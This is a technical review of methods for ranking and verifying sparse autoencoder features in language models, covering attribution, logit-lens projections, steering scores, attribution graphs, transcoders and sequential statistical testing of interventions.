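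A filter's more serious errors are the features it leaves out, because nobody tests them later. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two shortlists of 100 features from SAEs with about two million features. One list contained the features whose activations differed most between a misaligned model and an aligned one. The other contained the features whose attribution differed most between good and bad answers from the misaligned model. The researchers steered with every feature on both lists and had GPT-5 grade the results. In two case studies, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. However, the first list came from comparing two models and the second from comparing two kinds of answer, so the improvement may not come entirely from attribution's use of gradients.

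Contrast scores are useful for choosing many features to steer with at once, but they don't find the best set. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma-2-2B with features chosen by mean difference. The success rate rose from 38.5% to 46.9% for changing sentiment and from 62.5% to 73.8% for avoiding toxic text. They then kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets did better than the original top 100, although with 32 attempts a few would probably do so by chance. Adding more features eventually stopped helping or made the results worse.

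Some shortlists contain no useful features. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) selected 300 features by how often they activated and how well they correlated with whether the model's answers were correct. Ablating a single feature changed the model's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the 50 to 300 features that had the largest ablation effects didn't improve accuracy or calibration, and often made both worse.

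Gradients take little more compute than activations alone, so activation scores are most useful when a researcher has only stored activations or when the outcome has no gradient, such as a grade for a long answer. Attribution is sometimes still possible for a graded behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled answers with and without the behaviour and used the log-probability of each answer as the metric, so they didn't need to differentiate the grade.

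## Scores read from output directions and weights

Activation scores describe when a feature is active. Several other proxies use the model's weights and the feature's decoder direction, which is the same for every prompt, and some need no prompts.

### Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's unembedding matrix to activations from earlier layers, as if they were the final ones. Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin applied it to SAE decoder directions in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024). If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, the feature's *direct projection* onto that token is

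$$\ell_{i,t} = u_t \cdot d_i$$

The feature directly promotes the tokens with the highest values. For one feature in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, the top five tokens are all forms of "hair".

To see what this leaves out, compare it with the slope used in attribution. The final activation is the edited activation plus everything that later layers add. If $g_t$ is the gradient of token $t$'s logit and $\sigma$ is the scale of the final normalisation, held constant, then

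$$d_i \cdot g_t = \frac{u_t \cdot d_i}{\sigma} + \text{slope through later layers}$$

Direct projection keeps only the first term, the feature's direct effect on the logits. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) similarly describes the logit lens as setting the contributions of later layers to zero. Suppose the California feature raises the logit of "Sacramento" by 0.02 per unit directly and by 0.40 through later layers that look up the capital. The projection would capture about 5% of the total slope (0.02 of 0.42).

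If a feature acts mainly through later layers, the projected tokens may be a side effect. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that reading them as the feature's purpose gives "illusory" interpretations. A component may also matter because it changes where later heads attend, which a list of promoted tokens can't show. If researchers know which later components the feature acts through, they can multiply its direction by those components' weights before applying the unembedding.

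The projection is more reliable near the output. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared it with measured direct effects for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 and found that the two differed only in magnitude. The comparison deliberately excluded indirect effects, which the logit lens cannot measure, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

### Testing whether the projected tokens rise

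*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, uses the 20 tokens with the highest projections as a feature's representative tokens and scores the feature against them in two ways. The *input score* is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the list. The *output score* comes from a short experiment:

1. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
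2. Raise the feature's activation by 10 times the highest activation of any feature there.
3. Find the representative token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and record its rank $r$ and probability $p$.

With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the output score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

minus the same quantity without the edit. On a neutral prompt the subtracted part is close to zero, so one forward pass per feature is enough. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket exceeds 0.99 for any token in the top 2,000, and the score is nearly the same as the probability $p$.

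The output score is therefore a small steering experiment that uses one strength and one prompt. Unlike direct projection, it includes effects that pass through later layers. But it covers only the tokens that the projection lists, so a feature that strongly promotes other tokens can score close to zero.

One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", and its top projected tokens are forms of the same word. It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at medium strength has no clear effect on the text, but at high strength the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to pass the identity of the current word to later layers, which use it to predict what usually follows. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produces fluent sentences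 about hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. A low output score in a middle layer is only weak evidence that a feature is unimportant, because features there may work mostly through features in later layers.

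Filtering features by output score improved steering. The generated texts contained an average of 0.5–0.6 representative tokens without a filter and 1.1–1.4 when only features scoring at least 0.9 were used. Random subsets of the same size brought no significant gain. Some of the improvement is expected, because the filter and the outcome use the same list of tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model rates each text for the intended concept, fluency and following the instructions, and the final score combines the three on a scale from 0 to 2. The results for Gemma-2-9B are:

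| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's main reported gain, two to three times, comes from comparing the third row with the first. Filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 relative to the rerun, which used the same setup. The filter also drops every concept whose feature scores too low, so the filtered average covers fewer concepts.

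*From Input to Output* (2026) averages performance over different fractions of concepts kept. On 500 concepts in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a filter that used descriptions of both a feature's inputs and its effects scored 23.2% higher than no filter and 30.5% higher than the output-score filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that selecting features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token worked better than the output score in three models. The output score can identify some features that steer well, but its advantage depends on the model and on how many concepts the researcher drops.

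### Crowded directions and steering strength

Khan and colleagues also asked whether the decoder directions alone could predict the strength at which a feature reached the 10-point rise in refusals in their steering sweep. They used two scores. One is the highest cosine similarity between the feature's direction and any other in the dictionary. The other, *neighbour density*, is the average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest directions, a set $N_i$:

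$$\text{density}_i = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{j \in N_i} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Moving the activation along one feature's direction also moves it along similar directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, steering 5 units along one moves the activation about 2 units along the other. A refusal feature with many similar neighbours that also promote refusal should therefore need less steering strength than an isolated one.

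The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and the required strength. A negative value means that features with denser neighbourhoods tended to need less strength. Some features never reached the 10-point threshold, so the table shows results with and without them.

| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | −0.29 | −0.21 |
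| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger dictionary | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The right-hand column is closer to practical use, because a researcher choosing features doesn't know in advance which ones will fail. The strongest result, −0.55, comes from 73 features.

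These scores can order features but are poor predictors of the strength each one needs. In four of the five Gemma settings where Khan and colleagues fitted a regression, it explained at most 7% of the variance in held-out features, and in the fifth, layer 36 of the 9B model, it did worse than predicting the average. This is partly because the sweep used a coarse grid of strengths. In layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The scores were better at separating easy features (those needing a strength of 3 or less) from harder ones. When one feature of each kind was compared, the scores correctly identified the easy one 61–82% of the time.

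The correlation was weak in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B and weaker in the deeper layer of Gemma-2-9B. The strength grid may again be part of the cause. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, each step on the grid applied about 2.5 times as much force as in layer 22, and many outputs became nonsense. In layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of features never reached the threshold. Depth had no consistent effect in Llama, where neighbour density was a slightly better predictor in the deeper layer and maximum similarity was a worse one.

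Qwen is the clearest exception. Among its features that reached the threshold, density had no relation to strength. Features that did not reach it tended to be the crowded ones, so a researcher applying the rule from Gemma would have favored features that were more likely to fail.

Even in Gemma, the result may be specific to refusal. Khan and colleagues compared each feature's neighbours with the average direction of all the features they had selected as relevant to refusal. The neighbours of easy features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with that average as the neighbours of hard features. Being crowded may help only when the neighbours support the target behaviour, in which case some of the steering effect comes from them rather than from the feature. The study also used only features that had already been shown to change the model's output, so it doesn't show that geometry can find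 such features in a whole dictionary.

With the larger dictionary in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, neighbour density, a geometric measure, correlated more strongly with the required strength (−0.44) than the change in refusals under a low-compute intervention at a strength of 1 did (−0.34). Measuring that change took 100 completions per feature.

### How much context a feature reads

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a score that uses gradients in the other direction, from a feature back to the prompt. Let $J_t$ be the squared length of the gradient of the feature's activation with respect to the embedding of token $t$. Dividing by the total gives each token's share of the influence, $p_t$, and *nonlocality* is the entropy of these shares:

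$$p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_s J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

$H$ is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. The score is an average over 32 of the feature's strongest activations, each with up to 128 tokens of context. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored near the bottom of the range, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0 bits.

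The main tests examine what activates a feature. In one, Lin and colleagues took features that are more active in reasoning than in other text and inserted the words that usually activate them into unrelated passages. Some features responded to the words alone, while others needed the context. In pairs with one feature of each kind, the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality 73–84% of the time. Features with high nonlocality were also somewhat more likely to stay active when the text was paraphrased (correlation 0.27).

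Nonlocality poorly predicts a feature's effect on the output. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that an earlier method had selected to defend DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B against jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Of these, 21 had a nonlocality of zero because they were active almost only on the first token of a plain harmful request. Steering with those 21 raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 51.1% to 91.1%, compared with 63.0% for a random direction of the same length. With the other four, which do respond to the content of the request, the share was 50.4%. The score helped explain what the effective features were, but keeping only features with high nonlocality would have discarded them.

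In a second steering test, features with high nonlocality worked slightly better than the others. The same model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 86.5% to 91.1% when the researchers steered with the fifth of features with the highest nonlocality scores. It also rose to 90.3% with the lowest fifth and 90.1% with random features, so most of the gain did not depend on nonlocality. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, steering with either the highest or the lowest fifth reduced accuracy. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as evidence that nonlocality reliably predicts the effect of steering.

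### Replacing the MLP layers

Direct projection would be more informative if it also followed a feature's influence through later layers. This is difficult mainly because each MLP layer passes its input through thousands of neurons, and the effect of one feature depends on what else is in that input. A *transcoder* avoids the neurons by using an MLP layer's input to predict the layer's output as a sum of a few features. It has the same form as an SAE, but an SAE reconstructs the vector it reads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers.

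Suppose feature $s$ writes $d_s$ to the stream and a later feature $t$ reads the stream at the same position with encoder weights $e_t$. Ignoring normalisation, the direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ is

$$f_s\,(e_t \cdot d_s)$$

This is like an attribution, but with the later feature's encoder weights in place of the gradient. The product $e_t \cdot d_s$ is a *virtual weight*, which is the same for every prompt.

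Attention and normalisation are still nonlinear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) run the original model on a prompt, record the attention weights and the normalisation scale, and hold them at those values. Each attention head then applies a fixed transformation to one position's activation and copies a fixed fraction of the result to another position. The total input to each feature, before its own cut-off, becomes an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error terms.

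Suppose a feature receives +1.2 from feature A, −0.5 from feature B and +0.2 from an error term, for a total input of 0.9. Removing A lowers the total to −0.3, so with a ReLU the feature becomes inactive and its activation falls by 0.9, not 1.2. The direct contributions are linear, but effects over several steps may not be.

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use this structure to find a circuit with one forward and one backward pass. During the backward pass, they stop the gradient at every feature whose attribution is below a threshold, so influence that would pass through a discarded feature doesn't count. On 20 two-name sentences in GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits recovered more of the output than circuits pruned after the backward pass.

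Ameisen and colleagues use *cross-layer transcoders*, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later layer. They trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A *replacement model* is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for a transcoder.

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the transcoders of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own tasks, so the two figures are not comparable.

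To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as constants. The resulting *local replacement model* matches the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. Adding the errors back guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* shows the direct contributions within a local replacement model. Its nodes are active features, prompt tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and its edges are the contributions between them. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph:

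1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting table $A$.
2. Add up the influence along paths of every length: $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$.
3. Rank the nodes by their total influence on the output logits, and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of it.
4. Keep the edges that account for 98% of the influence that remains.

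An edge's share is its absolute value divided by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node, so edges of 3 and −1 have shares of 0.75 and 0.25. A path's strength is the product of its shares, so a path with shares of 0.75 and 0.4 contributes 0.3 to the score. The score includes effects through intermediate features, which direct projection misses, but taking absolute values removes the signs of those effects. Pruning typically leaves about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. On one prompt about an acronym, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% enlarged the graph from 55 nodes to 236.

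The graphs cannot show why an attention head attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". The graphs also omit inactive features, even when the answer depends on those features having been suppressed.

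Virtual weights could in principle describe connections across all prompts, with no need for a separate graph each time. In practice, many of the largest ones connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_t f_s]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\,(e_t \cdot d_s)$$

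More of the top connections then make sense, but computing the score now requires activation data. The score also tends to miss inhibition, because when one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are rarely active at the same time.

### Checking the graph in the original model

A replacement model can match the original model's outputs but compute them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder represented a multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step circuits with the same behaviour. Cross-layer features make this possible because they can write directly to distant layers. According to a longer account of the same work, common sparsity penalties encourage it. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible example in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce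 each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph shows only one step.

They therefore test the graph's predictions by changing features in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this check is partly independent because the result comes from the original model's output, even though the features come from the transcoder. If the graph showed a false mechanism, its predicted effects would tend not to appear.

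On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and used KL divergence to measure how much the original model's output changed. Total influence predicted these effects best, followed by the direct edge to the output and then activation. For effects of one feature on another, the rank correlation between influence and the measured change was 0.72.

These checks are easier to pass than they may seem. The researchers kept attention fixed in the original model as well, so the tests leave out any effect a feature has by redirecting attention. This also makes a feature's direct effect on the next feature almost certain to appear, so only later steps really test the graph. The researchers often had to push features to negative values, rather than to zero, to change the model's answer.

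A broader test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in their activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The similarity fell over later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions. An attribution graph is therefore more useful for choosing which features to test than for predicting the size of effects many layers later.

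### Comparing the costs

The scores differ greatly in how much compute they require. The estimates below are for a model with 2 billion parameters, a stream of 2,000 dimensions, a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and, except in the last row, one layer's dictionary of 16,384 features. The unit is the compute needed to process one token in a forward pass.

| Score | Data needed | Compute, in tokens | What it predicts |
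|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour density | none | 270 | which features need less steering |
| Direct projection | none | 4,100 | tokens the feature promotes directly |
| Output score | one neutral prompt | 82,000 | whether steering promotes those tokens |
| Nonlocality | text that activates each feature | 67 million | how much context the feature reads |
| Replacement model | about 1 billion training tokens | 95 billion | effects between features on a given prompt |

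The compute estimate for nonlocality assumes a feature halfway through the model and 32 separate forward and backward passes up to that layer. By this estimate, nonlocality takes far more compute than the output score, even though the output score involves intervening on the feature. Ablating every active feature on 1,000 prompts, as in the earlier worked example, would require processing 2 billion tokens.

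The last row is Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, about 210 hours on one H100 processor. That training covers every layer, and researchers can reuse the transcoder for any number of prompts, but it fits only one version of the model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the share of influence that the graph could trace to the prompt's tokens, instead of to error terms, fell by about 0.3. The share hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring facts.

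A full graph needs one backward pass per active feature. With about 100 active features on each of 100 tokens, that is about 10,000 passes, although starting from the output and expanding only the most influential nodes reduces the number. Attribution in the original model can rank features by their effect on one answer with a single backward pass and no transcoder. The extra computation for a graph is worthwhile mainly when the researcher wants to know which features act through which others.

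## Spending a limited number of interventions

Researchers often rank all the candidate features with a proxy, then intervene on those at the top and report their exact effects. Kramár and colleagues call the intervention stage *verification*. The main risk is that the proxy ranks an important feature too low for it to be tested.

### Important features outside the shortlist

In the "Turkish" example from Guo and colleagues, the feature that suppressed the right answer ranked 23rd out of 39 under the statistical method FDFI. A researcher who tested only the top 20 would have missed it.

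A random check of the remaining features may not reveal such misses. Suppose a researcher has 20,000 candidates and tests the top 200, and 20 important features are among the other 19,800. The researcher then tests 200 of those at random. The chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{200}{19{,}800}\right)^{20} \approx 0.18$$

An even chance would take about 700 random tests, and a 95% chance about 2,750. If the 200 random tests find nothing, the researcher can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 important features remain. That result only weakly supports the claim that nothing outside the shortlist matters, but the data do support the narrower claim that certain features had the largest effects among those tested.

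Extra tests are more useful where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Suppose a reliability score, such as the ratio of second-order to first-order terms, flags 2,000 of the leftover features. If these include 16 of the 20 missed ones, testing 200 of the flagged features at random has about an 82% chance of finding at least one of the 16.

The random-subset method from Kramár and colleagues offers a way to set an upper limit on missed effects. Let $D$ be the method's estimate of a component's effect, and let $s$ be the standard error of that estimate. To test whether the component's true effect could be as large as $\theta$, they compute

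$$t = \frac{\theta - |D|}{s}$$

With $D = 0.05$ and $s = 0.1$, an effect of 0.3 gives $t = 2.5$. If the true effect were 0.3, data this low would occur less than 1% of the time. The component with the weakest evidence against a large effect sets the limit for the whole group. The subset method provides a limit that a few single-feature tests can't, but it can still miss features that matter only in combination.

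### Choosing and testing on separate text

Some rules for shortlisting features pick ones that are hardly worth testing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes two failed attempts with SAEs for small Pythia models. Ranking features by how often they were active returned features that were nearly always on, with "the" as their top token. Ranking them by selectivity at first returned twelve features whose top tokens appeared only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, which was too few occurrences to intervene on.

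In the final procedure, between 605 and 1,453 features in each SAE passed the selection threshold, and the study tested the top 150. It trained the SAEs on 60% of the text, selected features on another 20% and tested them on the last 20%. Some features rank high partly by luck, and testing them on the text used for selection would count that luck as part of their effect. The paper also does not report as a result that all 150 features passed the threshold, because the selection rule guarantees it.

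### Guided-AP

Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for untested components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang introduce Guided-AP, which measures the errors (exact effect minus attribution) in a small sample and uses them to correct the rest. On a single prompt, many errors have the same sign. In roughly half the cases examined in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign.

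With a budget of 256 exact measurements for one layer's MLP neurons, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution of every neuron with one backward pass.
2. Sort the neurons by absolute attribution, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure eight random neurons from each group exactly.
3. Calculate the median of these 64 errors.
4. Measure the 192 remaining neurons with the largest absolute attributions exactly.
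5. Add the median error to the attribution of every neuron without an exact measurement.

Suppose that five sampled errors are −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and +0.50. The median is −0.03, and adding it to an untested estimate of 0.20 gives 0.17. The mean is +0.076, and adding that instead would move most of the estimates in the wrong direction.

The main baseline uses the same running time to measure only the neurons with the largest attributions. The table shows how much lower Guided-AP's average absolute error was than the baseline's.

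| Model | Neurons per layer | Two-name sentences | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17% | 18% | 14% |

In the largest model, the 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. The results for that model come from 10 to 40 prompts per task, compared with 100 for Gemma.

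The sample has to be representative. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest attributions instead, the error in eight of nine settings was higher than with no shift. For Gemma on the two-name sentences, the error nearly doubled.

The error was already small before these gains. In a smaller comparison on Gemma, the total error of plain attribution patching was 1.4–1.8% of the total size of the effects, and Guided-AP lowered it to 0.7–1.2%. Both Guided-AP and the comparison method found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding the same number to every untested estimate leaves their order unchanged, although it can reorder small effects when they are ranked by absolute value. Guided-AP therefore makes the untested estimates more accurate but does little to bring a missed neuron onto the shortlist.

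A second version corrects average effects over many prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts and calculated the average attribution error for each measured head. They then added this error to the head's average attribution on 100 new prompts, without making exact measurements on those prompts. On factual prompts, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% in one model and 79% in the other. They estimate that, where the correction helps, an analysis must cover about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the compute the correction uses. For shorter analyses, measuring more heads exactly is the better use of compute.

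On two-name sentences in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same correction raised the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is −0.10, a correction of −0.15 reduces its size to 0.05, but a correction of −0.25 increases it to 0.15. The correction probably failed in Qwen2.5 because the researchers measured heads on the prompts where the heads' attributions were large, and the errors there may not have been typical.

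Zhang, Zheng and Wang leave sparse features to future work. For ablation to zero, the shift would have to apply only to active features, because the estimates for inactive ones are already exact. There may also be less error to correct, since single-gradient estimates for SAE features in GPT-2 Small were very close to the exact effects.

### When to stop testing

Repeating an ablation on the same prompt gives the same result, apart from rounding, so the uncertainty in an average effect comes from the choice of prompts. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the effect seems clear, which makes false findings more likely. If a feature has no effect and a researcher runs a standard 5% test at ten evenly spaced points during data collection, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

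*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with *confidence sequences*. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time and still have a valid interval. The simplest kind requires a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of the normal logit difference that a patch restores, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

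The table compares three kinds of 95% interval after 2,000 runs. The last row comes from Asiaee's tests on GPT-2 Small.

| Interval | Allows repeated checks | Distance from the estimate to each end |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, fixed number of runs | no | 0.030 |
| Hoeffding sequence | yes | 0.070 |
| Betting sequence | yes | about 0.005 |

Hoeffding intervals depend only on the number of runs and the range of the score. A betting sequence also uses the variation in the results. To test whether the true average could be $m$, it starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each run by

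$$1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)$$

Here $Y_t$ is the score and $\lambda_t$ is a bet chosen before the run. If $m$ is the true average, the bets make no profit on average, and the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, the researcher can reject $m$ with 95% confidence.

Asiaee used this to test sets of attention heads on two-name sentences. The betting method needed 102 prompt pairs to show that a set of 13 heads restores at least 90% of the logit difference, and the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875. To show that the heads restore at least 95%, betting needed 357 pairs, while the Hoeffding sequence had not succeeded after 2,000. These are favourable cases because the heads restored about 97% of the difference with little variation. A single SAE feature with a small, variable effect would probably need many more prompts.

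A researcher can also use Asiaee's method to concentrate on suspected failures. For example, they could draw 70% of the tests from the intended distribution and 30% from the suspicious cases, then weight each result to offset how much more or less often the new scheme selects it. The weighting keeps the overall average correct. In one test on an image classifier, this kind of sampling took 131 runs instead of 64 to confirm a high score, so it is better suited to finding failures than to confirming success.

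### Testing many features

If none of the 200 features on a shortlist had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would flag about ten. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that intervening on features doesn't solve this problem. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of features tested. For a Hoeffding interval that extends 0.05 on each side, this raises the number of runs from 738 for one feature to about 1,800 for each of the 200. If the researcher picked the 200 by looking at exact effects for a larger group on the same prompts, the correction has to divide by the size of that larger group.

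Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applies a less strict correction to ablation tests of SAE features. It limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the average share of reported features that are false findings. Each feature gets an *e-value*, which works like the capital in a betting sequence. With $K$ candidates and a rate of $\alpha$, the procedure reports the largest group of $k$ features whose e-values are all at least

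$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

On two-name sentences in GPT-2 Small, Khera identified six of 89 candidate features while limiting the false discovery rate to 5%. To select six features at that limit, each must have an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. The method remains valid when features are correlated, and the researcher can stop testing at any time.

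Khera also tried *knockoffs*, which compare each feature with an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features. This method found none of the six. But knockoffs test whether a feature helps predict the outcome, which is different from what an ablation tests. In an artificial task with known answers, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries but was more likely to find features with larger effects. Some of the other 83 candidates in GPT-2 may therefore have effects too small for the procedure to detect.

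### Reusing results in another dictionary

Researchers training a new SAE could skip many interventions if the exact effects measured on an earlier SAE still applied. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, but not in language models. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed and sampled 128 features from each. A matching algorithm paired each feature with one in every other SAE so that the decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall.

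Li ablated each feature and its match separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$. A pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

with both sums running over the test images. This means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first one.

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
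|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li matched features to an SAE with random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches. The successes are therefore real, but the results are too variable to assume that an effect carries over. The layer 6 SAEs had the lowest share of passing pairs and the most active features per token, about 550.

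Similar decoder directions are not enough, because the matched features also have to be active in the same places and at similar strengths. Li combines these conditions into a *layer error*:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $c = 0.98$ and $r = 1$, the layer error is 0.14 if $\rho$ is 0.95, but 0.43 if $\rho$ is 0.8.

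Predicting the outcome from whether the layer error passed a threshold of 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the cosine similarities of the features' encoder and decoder weights. Li added the layer-error rule after seeing the main results, but it also did better on new images and new features. At layer 6, the layer-error rule took 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers. It can still fail, as it did for one pair with a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

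In language models, researchers have mostly compared SAEs by their decoder directions, as Delisle and Tan did when they counted recurring features. Li's results suggest that such counts could overstate how many ablation effects recur. Cho and colleagues found that the effects of ablating single-word features differed more between families of SAEs than between model sizes within a family. They recommend testing SAE family as an experimental variable. A sensible way to reuse earlier results is to screen matched features by layer error, then repeat the ablations for the ones that matter most.

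### What to report about a feature's importance

An effect size means little without the choices that produced it. The examples below are invented.

| Item | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | attribution for ablation to zero, single gradient | different proxies underrate different features |
| Shortlist rule | top 200 by average absolute attribution, on separate prompts | selecting and testing on the same prompts inflates effects |
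| Position | all tokens where the feature is active | effects vary greatly between tokens |
| Baseline | zero, with the SAE's error term unchanged | ablation and patching can give different answers |
| Size of change | median edit is 6% of the activation's length | larger edits tend to have larger effects |
| Controls | 200 features with similar activations at the same tokens | an unrelated edit may do as much |
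| Number tested | 200 from the top, 200 at random from the other 19,800 | it limits claims about untested features |

The report should also name the effect metric and the prompts, and give an interval for each effect. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the attribution on held-out prompts and the share of the edit that lies outside the range of observed activations.

The result of an intervention can depend on the size of the change. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified version of it by swapping some of their internal values between images. The two models gave the same answer 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.
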